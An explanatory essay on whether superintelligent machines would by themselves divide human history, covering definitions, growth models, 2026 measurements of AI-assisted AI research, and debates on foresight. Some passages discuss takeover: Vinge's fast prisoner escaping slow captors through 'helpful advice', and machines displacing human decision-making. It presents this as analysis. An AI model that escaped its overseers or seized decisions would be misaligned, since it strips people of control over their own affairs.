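# Would superintelligent machines by themselves be a breakpoint in human history?

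## What would it mean for superintelligence to be a breakpoint in history?

A superintelligence is a machine, or a system of machines, that far exceeds human thinking in nearly every field. Since the 1960s, some mathematicians, philosophers and science-fiction writers have argued that the first such machine would divide history in two, and many of them call the dividing line "the singularity". Other writers expect the machine to matter a great deal but think the real break would come from something else, such as changes to human beings or what societies choose to do with the machines. The two camps are often arguing about different things. "Singularity" has at least nine meanings, and people who use it seldom say what a break in history would consist of.

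### What counts as a superintelligence

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its first well-known definition in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected such a machine to design better ones, in what he called an intelligence explosion. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg gives Good's passage as one of two early examples of this family of ideas.

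In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, from social skills and general wisdom to creative work in science. His definition allows it to be a computer, a network of computers or even cultured brain tissue, and leaves open whether it is conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no single person can, they are not intellects and nobody can hold a conversation with them.

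*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, uses a much more demanding definition. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a machine that roughly matches the median person on most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence as a system that beats large organised groups of experts on virtually everything. Such a system would reliably outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time. The paper limits these imagined experts to the technology of 2010 so that they cannot build a superintelligence and use it to solve the problem. Programs such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do not qualify because each excels in only one domain.

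The DeepMind definition measures machines against the kind of body that Bostrom excluded in 1998. A single machine that only just met Bostrom's definition would be something like the best colleague anyone ever had, in every field at once, and it is easy to imagine the world absorbing one of those. A system that met the DeepMind definition would match a whole research field running at ten times its normal speed, so it is much easier to believe that it would change history unaided. People who disagree about that claim may have different machines in mind. Even the more capable system would be far from omnipotent. Genewein and colleagues point out that physics and the theory of computation would still limit it, and that nobody can be certain it would cure ageing or repair the climate.

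### Where "singularity" comes from

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through a tribute that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published in 1958 to his friend John von Neumann, one of the founders of modern computing, who had died the year before. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race". After that point, human affairs could no longer go on in their familiar form. Ulam's sentence leaves it unclear which of the two men chose the word. It is about technology and human life as a whole and doesn't mention intelligent machines, so a reader in 1958 might as easily have thought of the hydrogen bomb.

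Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, tied the word "singularity" to intelligence. In a 1983 magazine essay, which the futurist David Wood excerpts in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, Vinge wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. Ten years later, in *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth and named the creation of greater-than-human intelligence as its precise cause.

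In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), Vinge explained that he meant "singularity" as an analogy to both mathematics and physics. In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regularity fails, with or without an infinity. In physics, it is a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know. He did not mean that something must become infinite, though readers sometimes assume this and dismiss the idea because nothing in the real world becomes infinite. He considered fire, agriculture and the printing press as possible comparisons, and thought the rise of humankind among the animals was perhaps the closest.

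The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the word "singularity" with his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He uses it for a period in which technological change is so fast and deep that human life is "irreversibly transformed". He expects people to merge with their machines during this period, so the change would chiefly be to human beings themselves. By 2026 people were using the word even more loosely. That July, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the world was now in the singularity, and that it was all one exponential curve without a decisive tipping point. He can hardly have meant a point beyond which human affairs could not continue.

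### One word, several claims

In 1998, Bostrom distinguished three claims that people make when they speak of a "singularity". The first is that progress will become so fast that its curve looks vertical, the second is that superintelligence will come into existence, and the third is that nobody can foresee what follows. He called them verticality, superintelligence and unpredictability. If the first two came true and the third did not, we could say either that there had been no singularity or that there had been one whose nature Vinge had misjudged. Bostrom regarded the choice as purely verbal, but thought it worth settling before anyone argued further.

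Sandberg collected nine meanings from the literature:

- accelerating change
- technology that improves itself
- an intelligence explosion
- the emergence of superintelligence
- a prediction horizon, past which people cannot see
- a phase transition, that is, a shift to new forms of organisation, such as machines succeeding humanity
- a complexity disaster, in which growing interconnection pays better and better until it brings on a crisis
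- an inflexion point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down
- infinite progress in a finite time, which few if any writers find plausible

The largest groups in this list are close to Bostrom's three. The inflexion point is surprising because it is nearly the opposite of the first entry. Two people could agree that a singularity is coming in 2045 while one expects progress to speed up from then and the other expects it to slow down.

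The computer scientist Amnon Eden was more hopeful about the same disorder. Eden (2016) argued in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* that all careful accounts share three components, which are superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. He compared discontinuity to the event horizon of a black hole, a boundary that outsiders cannot see past and that nothing can cross back over. This image combines two ideas, a turning point in human affairs and a limit on what people can know in advance, and there is no obvious reason why they should always coincide. Eden did insist on distinguishing a singularity of artificial minds from a singularity of enhanced human beings. He thought that much of the public quarrel came from confusing these two, since writers usually present the first as a threat and the second as salvation.

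Wood distinguishes four usages of "singularity". In the mildest, a new technology overtakes an old one faster than the industry expected, as digital photography overtook film. Kurzweil's usage covers every part of life at once and includes a change in human nature. In the third, people fall to second place behind machines, and their fate comes to depend on what the machines do, much as the fate of gorillas now depends on people. Wood traces this usage to Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". The fourth is Vinge's, which emphasizes a future that nobody can foresee.

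Wood's definition combines several of these. It describes an unprecedented discontinuity in human history, triggered by machines comprehensively more intelligent than people, completed within a decade or so, with outcomes that are practically impossible to foresee. This describes something worth worrying about, but it can't help us decide whether superintelligence would cause the break, because the definition already includes the cause. The research group once called the Singularity Institute went further. In a line that Sandberg quotes, it defined the singularity as the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, so superintelligence would bring about the singularity by definition.

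Asking whether superintelligence by itself would be a breakpoint means treating it as a possible cause of the breakpoint, not as one of its components. The remaining components are then its possible effects.

### Four tests of a breakpoint

A breakpoint is a short period of history after which the basic conditions of human life are different. These writers describe four kinds of effects, and each can serve as a test: whether there is a break in the pace of change, in the human condition, in who makes decisions, and in how far ahead people can foresee the future.

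| Test | Bostrom | Sandberg | Eden | Wood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of change | Verticality | Accelerating change, self-improving technology, infinite progress | Acceleration | Sudden disruption of an industry |
| Human condition | – | Phase transition | Discontinuity | Kurzweil's transformed human life |
| Who decides | – | Phase transition, if machines succeed people | – | Machines outrank people |
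| Foresight | Unpredictability | Prediction horizon | Discontinuity | Vinge's unforeseeable future |

Fast change alone does not pass the pace test. A town that doubles in size every twenty years adds more houses each decade than in the one before, but this is not a break because the rule of growth stays the same. It would be a break if the town began to double every month. One of the growth models that Sandberg reviews expresses this difference mathematically. The stock of knowledge, X, grows at the rate X′ = gX^φ, where g is a positive constant and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ equals 1, knowledge doubles at even intervals. If φ is greater than 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Few people expect a real infinity. The usual reading, which Sandberg takes from the researchers Johansen and Sornette,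 is that an infinity in the formula suggests an abrupt change of regime near that date.

The human condition means the basic facts of life: people are born, need to work, grow old and die. If people stopped ageing, every arrangement that assumes they do, from pensions to inheritance, would lose its basis. A faster telephone falls far short of this test because it changes none of these facts.

Gorillas illustrate the test of who decides. A gorilla in a well-run reserve may eat better than its ancestors did and otherwise live much as they did, but people decide whether the reserve will exist next year. A change passes this test if it puts humanity in a similar position, however comfortable.

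A parent in a settled farming village could tell a child roughly what work the child would do at forty. If, within a few years, all parents became unable even to list the possibilities, that would be a break in foresight. Uncertainty about the date of superintelligence does not count. It is like the uncertainty in Wood's example of a nuclear bomb wired to a random trigger, where nobody can say when the bomb will go off but everybody knows what will happen when it does. A break in foresight also does not require the future to be completely unpredictable. When critics pressed him, Vinge (1998), in *Singularity: Vinge responds*, reduced his claim to saying that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. This more modest claim, about degree, is the better one to test. Bostrom also objected to the stronger claim on practical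 grounds, because if nothing could be known about the aftermath, nobody would have any reason to try to steer towards a good one.

A change can pass one test without passing another. In what Sandberg calls a linear takeover, an idea he draws from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year (Y = a + bt), without accelerating. For a long time the machines are so far below people that hardly anyone notices their progress. Then they pass through the fairly narrow range of human ability and keep improving. This change fails the pace test, but it could still pass the test of who decides, because the machines would from then on be more capable than people.

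The opposite case came up on a mailing list in 1997, when a correspondent defined the singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. Bostrom (1997), in *Re: Black Goo*, replied that by this definition the singularity would not occur for him if he found some way to make a meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, even amid immensely accelerated change and an explosion of computing power. Such a future would meet the test for pace but not the one for foresight. His reply also shows that the result of the foresight test depends on who is making the prediction, which is a weakness. Tests can give different results in more ordinary cases too. When a foreign army conquers a province overnight, who makes the decisions changes completely, but the people go on farming, ageing and dying as they did the week before.

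No one has settled how many of the four tests a change must pass to count as a breakpoint. A change that passed all four would be one by almost anyone's definition. If a change passes only some, saying which ones is more informative than arguing about the label.

A breakpoint has to happen within a "short stretch" of time, but how short is open to question. Vinge distinguished a hard takeoff, which might take less than a hundred hours, from a soft one, which would take years and whose beginning and end people might dispute. Eden allowed for anything from a few hours to several decades. All of these are brief by historical standards. Vinge recalled that when a 1982 AI conference discussed the gentlest version, in which humanity and its machines grow together into a sort of single organism, an audience member said he figured this had happened centuries ago. A transformation that takes centuries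 and that most people can live through without noticing may be profound, but it is not a breakpoint.

### Three questions that people run together

Even if superintelligence would matter enormously, it does not follow that it would be the breakpoint in human history, or that it would be enough by itself to produce one.

An invention is epoch-making if it is important enough to name a period of history after. People speak of the space age because rockets made satellites, weather forecasts from orbit and Moon landings possible. But a family in 1975 worked, aged, voted and planned for its children on much the same terms as a family in 1955, so the space age passed none of the four tests. A period would almost certainly be named after superintelligence too, but that would not show that people would live on different terms because of it, or that the change would come when the machine arrived.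 Genewein and colleagues, who take the prospect seriously, suggest that even AGI may bring a series of transformative changes across science and technology rather than a single transformative step.

The physicist Eric Chaisson takes the separation furthest. In an essay for *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection Eden helped to edit, he compares galaxies, living things, societies and machines by the rate at which energy flows through them relative to their mass. He finds that change has been accelerating, and he accepts that something may come after human beings. But he thinks the approaching singularity is "neither more nor less significant than many other earlier singularities" in the history of the universe. Eden calls this a powerful counterargument because Chaisson accepts two of Eden's three components and rejects only discontinuity. The argument is powerful against the claim that the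 event would be unique in the cosmos, but weaker against the narrower claim that it would be a breakpoint in human history. Very little stands out on a scale that runs from the big bang to the present, and a change that is routine for the universe could still be the one after which people no longer decide anything.

The third question is about causes, which a forest fire can illustrate. Wood quotes the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who wrote in 1873 of "the little spark which kindles the great forest". Suppose a walker drops a lit match and the forest burns. The match caused the fire, but it was not sufficient, since it would have gone out in a wet spring. It was not necessary either, because lightning could have started the same fire. The fire also needed oxygen, but nobody would mention that when explaining the fire, because oxygen is always there. Dry wood belongs in the explanation along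 with the match, because the wood might have been wet.

Superintelligence would be enough by itself if its existence brought about the break without needing other inventions, institutions or choices that might not follow. The break could still depend on things that are already in place and will stay in place, such as power stations and a world economy. But if it also required things that might not happen, such as the development of robots able to do the physical work or the willingness of governments and firms to hand over their decisions, superintelligence could only trigger the break, and whether it occurred would depend heavily on those other conditions.

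Whether superintelligent machines are necessary for a breakpoint is a separate question from whether they are sufficient, though evidence about the first is often used to argue about the second. Vinge allowed that greater-than-human intelligence might come from biology, or from close links between people and computers, as well as from machines alone. If he was right, a breakpoint could happen without superintelligent machines, but this doesn't tell us whether such machines would be enough to cause one.

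## Why do some hold that superintelligence would be enough by itself?

Some people think superintelligence would be enough by itself because the machine would bring about the many other changes needed to transform human life. In a passage that Vinge quotes, Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. On this view, the machine would make every later invention, so nobody would have to wait for a separate breakthrough in medicine or robotics. The idea still has many followers. The economics blogger Noah Smith, introducing Naam's sceptical essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), notes that many people in the AI world expect a "fast takeoff" as AI gets better at improving itself.

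Good, Vinge and the philosopher David Chalmers, who worked the argument out step by step in 2010, offer three routes to a break: through speed, through power and through the limits of foresight. Put together, their case has six premises:

1. A machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task can design a machine better than itself.
2. Each improvement helps to bring the next one sooner, and this continues until machines are far beyond people.
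3. When machines improve that fast, the rest of the world changes fast too.
4. Human beings hold their position over other animals because of their intelligence.
5. A being as far above people in intelligence as people are above animals would hold the same position over people.
6. People cannot foresee what such a being would do, or what the world would be like with it.

Premises 1 to 3 lead to a break in pace, premises 4 and 5 to a break in who decides, and premise 6 to a break in foresight. None of the premises directly concerns the human condition. Writers who expect superintelligence to end ageing usually argue from the break in pace, because they expect the machine to find the cure.

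### A machine that designs a better machine

In Good's reasoning for premise 1, people build the first ultraintelligent machine, which is better than they are at every intellectual activity, including design. That machine can therefore build one that people could not, which means one better than itself.

Good compared his machine with the cleverest individual, but thousands of people work together to build a leading AI system, relying on decades of earlier work. A machine only slightly cleverer than the cleverest person might still be a worse designer than the company that made it. Many copies of it would have to work together, or it would have to be a superintelligence in the more demanding sense that Genewein and colleagues use, which by definition outperforms large organised groups of experts. If either condition is added, premise 1 looks fairly safe.

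Chalmers used "AI" for a machine of human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that AI will lead to AI+, because people can usually improve a working method a bit, and that AI+ will lead to AI++, because each generation can design a better one. Both steps assume that nothing stops the process, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention.

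The condition is a problem for the claim that superintelligence would be enough by itself, because lack of interest and prevention are matters of choice. If AI+ leads to AI++ only when nobody stops it, the breakpoint depends partly on what people do. The problem is smaller if "superintelligence" already means AI++, but then the claim assumes that most of the intelligence explosion has already happened.

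Chalmers's argument that intelligence would keep rising relied on a proportionality thesis, which says that whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent systems rises at least in proportion. His evidence was Alan Turing. Chalmers thought the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing helped to invent the computer and the average person would have produced nothing of importance. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) makes two objections. First, the example comes from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, so it can't show that the returns persist over many rounds of improvement. Second, Chalmers conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, but they designed no computers.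 Both objections seem right, and they leave the proportionality thesis with little support, though they don't show that it is false.

### Growth that breaks and growth that does not

Even if machines keep improving one another, a break in the pace of progress depends on the shape of the growth curve, and very different curves can look alike for years.

In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), Kurzweil showed the futurist philosopher Max More equations for the feedback between machines and knowledge. In these equations, computing power, V, is proportional to W, the knowledge of how to build computers, and knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power. So V = aW and dW/dt = bV, where a and b are constants, which together give dW/dt = abW. Because knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its current level, it grows exponentially, like savings at compound interest.

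An exponential curve has no special point. Kurzweil writes of a "knee of the curve" after which growth becomes explosive, but the position of the knee depends on the scale of the graph. If we plot 10% growth over fifty years, the line seems to take off around year forty, but if we plot it over a hundred years, the line looks flat at year forty and bends near year ninety. Kurzweil also considers what happens if spending on computers grows exponentially at the same time. His equations then lead to a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially but the value is still finite at every date. The formula he prints actually rises more slowly than a double exponential.

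In the simplest case of hyperbolic growth, dx/dt = kx², the percentage growth rate is proportional to x, so a machine twice as capable improves at twice the percentage rate. If x starts at 1, the solution is x = 1/(1 − kt). The table compares this, with k = 0.1 a year, to continuous exponential growth of 10% a year.

| Year | Exponential growth (dx/dt = 0.1x) | Hyperbolic growth (dx/dt = 0.1x²) |
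|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.72 | infinite |

The exponential quantity doubles about every seven years forever. The hyperbolic one takes five years to double, then two and a half, then one and a quarter, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. The equation therefore reaches infinity in year 10, and that date stays the same however anyone draws the graph. No real machine would become infinitely capable, so the equation would have to fail before then.

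Kurzweil's friend Hans Moravec, a roboticist, thought the original equations were too pessimistic because independent inventions multiply one another's effects. For example, an algorithm that halves the work and a circuit that doubles the number of components together make a computer four times as useful. If computing power therefore rises exponentially with knowledge (V = e^W), both become infinite at a finite date. The two men agreed that this was too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. Kurzweil returned to his own assumption but let the resources for computing grow with knowledge as well. Total computing power is then proportional to W², and it again becomes infinite at a finite date. The exchange in More and Kurzweil concludes that the choice between a "wall", where change becomes infinite, and a "surge", where it is only very fast, "results from a rather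 subtle difference in our assumptions".

Small differences in φ, again the strength of the feedback, lead to very different growth. Suppose dx/dt = 0.1x^φ, with x starting at 1 and time measured in years. After fifty years, x reaches 58 if φ is 0.9, 148 if φ is 1, and 1,024 if φ is 1.1. In the last case, x goes to infinity in year 100. Nobody knows the exponent for machine intelligence to within a tenth, or has much reason to think it would stay constant.

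### Do improvements get harder to find?

In a 1998 exchange with Vinge on this question, the economist Robin Hanson suspected that many people were picturing a single engineer that repeatedly makes itself 1% smarter, while the task never gets harder. If the first round takes a month and each later round takes 1/1.01 as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds are finished in 101 months. But if each round is also 1% harder than the one before, every round takes a month and growth is only exponential. If each is 2% harder, the rounds get longer.

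Hanson thought experience favoured the slower versions. Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable things first, and the benefit of further schooling eventually falls off. Average IQ scores rose a great deal over the twentieth century, but steadily. For decades computers made chip designers far more capable, but chips kept improving at much the same rate because the design problems also became harder.

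Thorstad develops this into a general case against sustained acceleration. He starts with the burden of proof. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which is slower than most accounts of an intelligence explosion require. Proponents therefore usually assume hyperbolic growth. In Bostrom's 2014 model, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months and approaches infinity at eighteen months. Claims like these need strong evidence, and a past trend is not enough. World population grew so quickly in the twentieth century that a well-known 1960 model predicted it would reach infinity by 2026. The actual population that year was a little over eight billion.

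Thorstad expects a slowdown mainly because he thinks looking for ideas is like fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it yielded less than one. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving at the same pace only because companies put more money and people into the work. He argues that better researchers would not solve this problem, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who is looking.

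He adds that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. If nine-tenths of the steps in an algorithm become instantaneous and the last tenth stays as slow as before, the algorithm runs only ten times faster. Physical limits and costs also constrain progress. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions.

Thorstad also doubts that intelligence grows in proportion to computing power. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. Vinge had raised a similar worry in a later addition to his 1993 essay, where he named software complexity as the strongest argument against a singularity. He proposed a half-joking law that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power.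 Under that law, a computer a thousand times more powerful would be only about ten equal steps better, one for each doubling. Vinge suggested watching whether engineers managed to apply biological methods to huge parallel systems. They have since done roughly that with neural networks, which learn from data instead of following a hand-written program, so the worry about software complexity has weakened.

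There are decent replies to much of the rest. The chip figures can even support the other side. At one doubling every two years, chips doubled in capacity about twenty-one times between 1971 and 2014. The research effort needed to keep this up rose eighteenfold, a little over four doublings, so the difficulty doubled only once for every five doublings in capacity. The number of human researchers could not grow as fast as chip capacity, but the number of machine researchers might, because they run on chips. If research effort had doubled every time capacity did, it would have grown much faster than the difficulty, and progress would have accelerated. As Thorstad acknowledges, many arguments for an explosion already allow for diminishing returns. But this reply doesn't resolve the bottleneck. If researchers have to wait for an experiment, a factory or somebody's approval, adding a million more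 of them won't shorten the wait.

The evidence from performance is weaker than it looks, because whether a gain counts as linear or exponential depends on the scale, and intelligence has no agreed scale. In chess, for example, a lead of 400 rating points means odds of about ten to one anywhere on the scale, so a player whose rating rises linearly has exponentially rising odds against a fixed opponent. This weakens Thorstad's objection, but it weakens the claim he is attacking at least as much, since "intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate" means very little until somebody specifies the units.

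A more modest version of premise 2 withstands these objections. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may be no great threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". If a superintelligence did ten years of a whole field's research every year for a generation, that would be a break in pace, even if it never got any faster. Hanson would add that cheaper thinking doesn't always have this effect. A bakery whose accountant works ten times faster saves some money once, while a laboratory whose researchers work ten times faster makes discoveries ten times as often, at least until the easy ones run out.

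The argument still needs premise 3, that the rest of the world would keep up with the laboratory. Max More doubted it even though he expected a great surge. Economic bottlenecks could slow the use of research results, just as they slow research itself.

### What AI companies measured in 2026

By 2026 machines were doing part of the work of designing machines, so their contribution could be measured. *When AI builds itself*, a report from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the direct evidence has to come from inside AI companies.

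In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This is good evidence that machines can quickly take over the work of designing machines, but it doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If Claude's 26% took no time and the other 74% went at its old pace, the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true speedup could be higher, because people also use Claude for the work they lead themselves, or lower, because Claude's share takes some time too.

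Other figures from Anthropic are also consistent with a large change in the work and a smaller one in the pace. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that the company's engineers shipped eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In one of METR's *Notes*, informal updates from an organisation that evaluates AI models, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions an eightfold rise implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. But Anthropic judged in its August risk report, as described in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Both could be true, since The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the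 bottleneck had moved to the people who review the code, as Thorstad's argument about the slowest step would predict.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen steadily. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. These results count against the view that an intelligence explosion was already under way there. But they don't rule out that AI was helping a great deal, because if each advance is harder than the last, researchers have to work faster and faster just to keep progress steady.

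A month later DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This may partly be a reversal, but the article also uses the term differently from The Decoder. The article uses it for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. The Decoder uses it for a system that designs its successor entirely on its own, which it says nobody has achieved. Good's explosion needs something much closer to The Decoder's meaning.

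The most striking measurement is of pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of how well its base models predict the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (METR, 2026) calculated from these data that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to model size and the amount of computing, would suggest a slowdown instead. We cannot tell from these figures alone how much of the acceleration came from AIs doing research and how much from human ideas or better data, or how much more capable a given fall in loss makes a model.

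A burst of progress can also come from a single change of method, which boosts progress once, rather than from a feedback loop, which boosts it repeatedly. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, from the research institute Epoch AI, finds an acceleration around the time developers began training models to reason at length before answering. One of its four measures shows no acceleration. That measure comes from a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers had not been training models for such conditions.

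To tell exponential growth from hyperbolic growth, we would need to see the doubling time shrink several times over, after allowing for extra money and computing power. Less than a year of data can't show that, because the two curves in the table above are about half a percent apart after one year, well within the error of any of these measurements.

### Would people be to the machine as animals are to people?

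The argument from power depends only on a large gap in ability, so it holds even if the gap opened slowly, without an explosion. Vinge based it on the rise of humankind. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection allows, since it works through trial and error over many generations. People can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would make the future as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals. The machines would not be tools "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins, or chimpanzees".

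Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman machine. A weakly superhuman mind is like a human mind but faster. He illustrated this with a prisoner whose captors think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's planning would take about half a minute of the captors' time, so the prisoner would eventually think of some "helpful advice" that led to freedom. A strongly superhuman mind is also better in kind. A dog's mind, greatly sped up and run for a thousand years of dog life, would probably never arrive at a human insight, and Vinge thought the difference between people and strong superhumanity might be similar. Even weak superhumanity might be enough to escape a locked room, but the comparison with animals depends on the strong kind.

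Intelligence raised people above other animals only in combination with a shared stock of knowledge and enough people to use it. Hanson pointed out that human progress sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years, although brains did not run any faster. In his account, the decisive step was the combination of general language with many useful skills, which allowed inventions to spread and accumulate. A person who grew up alone in a forest, with no language or tools from others, would have little advantage over a chimpanzee. The need for shared knowledge is less of a problem for machines than it might seem, because they can start with most of what people have written down and can pass on what they learn by copying it. Still, premise 4 is true only of intelligence that can accumulate knowledge and act, so the distinction between intelligence and power matters here.

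Greater intelligence doesn't bring control over everything less intelligent. Vinge conceded in 1998 that people have never dominated bacteria, and he found it plausible that superhuman beings and people could likewise share the same territory. The superhuman beings might even prefer to live elsewhere. But bacteria live in places that people cannot control and hardly notice, whereas people depend on farms, power grids and money, which an intelligent machine could run. In this respect people seem more like gorillas than bacteria.

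The comparison with gorillas also fails because gorillas did not design people and had no say in what people would want. Bostrom argued in the same 1998 discussion that the builders of a superintelligence could influence its values, and that a machine would not rebel merely because it had become intelligent enough. Good's condition that the machine be docile also allows for a machine that does what people ask even though it is as far above them as they are above mice.

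Vinge answered that rules strict enough to keep such a machine obedient would make it less capable than a machine without them, and that competition would favour the more dangerous machine without rules. This may well be right, but it depends on rival companies and governments choosing to build that machine. Premises 4 and 5 give good reason to think that a strongly superhuman machine could take over humanity's decisions. To conclude that it would, we need a further claim about its goals or what its builders would do, because this does not follow from its intelligence alone.

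### The wall across the future

Vinge thought that science-fiction writers were the first to have trouble seeing past superintelligence. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology might do, had once set their galactic empires millions of years in the future. By the 1990s, he wrote, they felt "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations soon led to minds greater than their own, and they had no idea how to write about those. Even stories of travel between the planets now seemed to belong to the time after such minds appeared.

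Vinge had suggested that people would understand posthuman minds about as well as goldfish understand people. In their exchange, Hanson replied that minds do not fall on a single scale on which each is a mystery to those below. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem to have no abstract understanding of anything, whereas people have language, general reasoning and a good deal of science about how minds work. Anyone who can think abstractly can learn something about almost any mind, though perhaps slowly and with help, and groups can understand things that no member understands alone. Hanson therefore expected no sudden limit to what people can foresee. He thought the future gradually becomes harder to predict the further ahead we look, as it always has, and he accepted that new kinds of minds might make it somewhat harder.

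Another contributor observed that even insects predict people in a limited way. A butterfly knows nothing of human purposes, but it treats a large moving animal as a danger and is often right about humans.

Bostrom's objection was more ambitious. He made the practical complaint that nobody could steer towards a good future they knew nothing about, but he also offered some predictions. A superintelligence would probably spread into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent ones competed, people could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. And if people knew what a superintelligence valued, they could expect the world to move towards whatever satisfied those values. Similarly, a beginner playing a chess champion can't predict the champion's moves, but knows that the champion wants to win and so can predict who will win. Bostrom admitted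 that it might be hard to work out what would satisfy a given set of values, or to imagine living in the world that did. His method also requires us to know the values, since without them it gives only a list of possible futures.

Vinge said he had no decisive argument against Hanson. He still intuitively favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found the more sober view increasingly plausible. He could now imagine a superhuman being whose conscious thinking was not much deeper than a person's, but whose intuition was extraordinarily good because so much more was going on below consciousness. By the end of the discussion he had weakened his claim to "qualitatively less understandable" progress. Hanson, exasperated, complained that this amounted to saying that big changes would come when superhumans did.

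Hanson was a little unfair, because even the reduced claim could be enough for a break in foresight. A parent who wonders what work a child will do at forty is stuck once the likely possibilities can't be foreseen. Kurzweil offers the reassurance, in More and Kurzweil, that somebody will always understand the changes of the day, but this is little use to the parent if that somebody is a machine.

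Yet most of the uncertainty would come from the other two routes. The parent can't predict the child's working life because the world may change very fast, or because something other than people may be deciding how it changes. If a superintelligence arrived but the world kept changing at its usual pace and the machine did what people told it to do, the parent could still make a reasonable guess. This would be true even if the machine's thoughts were as far beyond the parent as ours are beyond a goldfish.

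## Why might superintelligence be epoch-making and still not be the breakpoint?

Max More and Ray Kurzweil are among the people who have looked forward to superintelligence the longest. Both expect machines far more intelligent than people, and both expect a break in history, but neither thinks the arrival of those machines would be the break. Two arguments lead to this position, and either can be accepted without the other. One is that the breakpoint is a change in human beings, which superintelligence only helps to bring about. The other is that superintelligence can't change the world without support, such as factories, money and willing people.

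### The break as a change in human beings

When More and Kurzweil discussed the subject in 2002, More distinguished three things that people call the singularity:

- The prediction horizon, or wall, which need not stand at a fixed date. It may keep moving ahead while the distance people can see gets shorter.
- An AI singularity, which he also named after Hans Moravec. Superintelligent machines follow immediately after human-level ones and leave people behind. People have no guaranteed place in this future, although in happier versions the machines raise them to their own level by copying their minds into computers.
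- A surge, in which people pass within a historically brief period into a posthuman condition. They no longer age, they are far more intelligent, and they can reshape their bodies and emotions. Progress speeds up, but its rate never comes close to infinity.

The AI singularity is the only version in which the machine's arrival is itself the break. Max More, who expected the surge, called superintelligence "a central aspect and driver" of the singularity, but not the only aspect. Another was the end of ageing, which he thought fairly likely to come first. In that case the human condition would change while people were still the most intelligent beings around.

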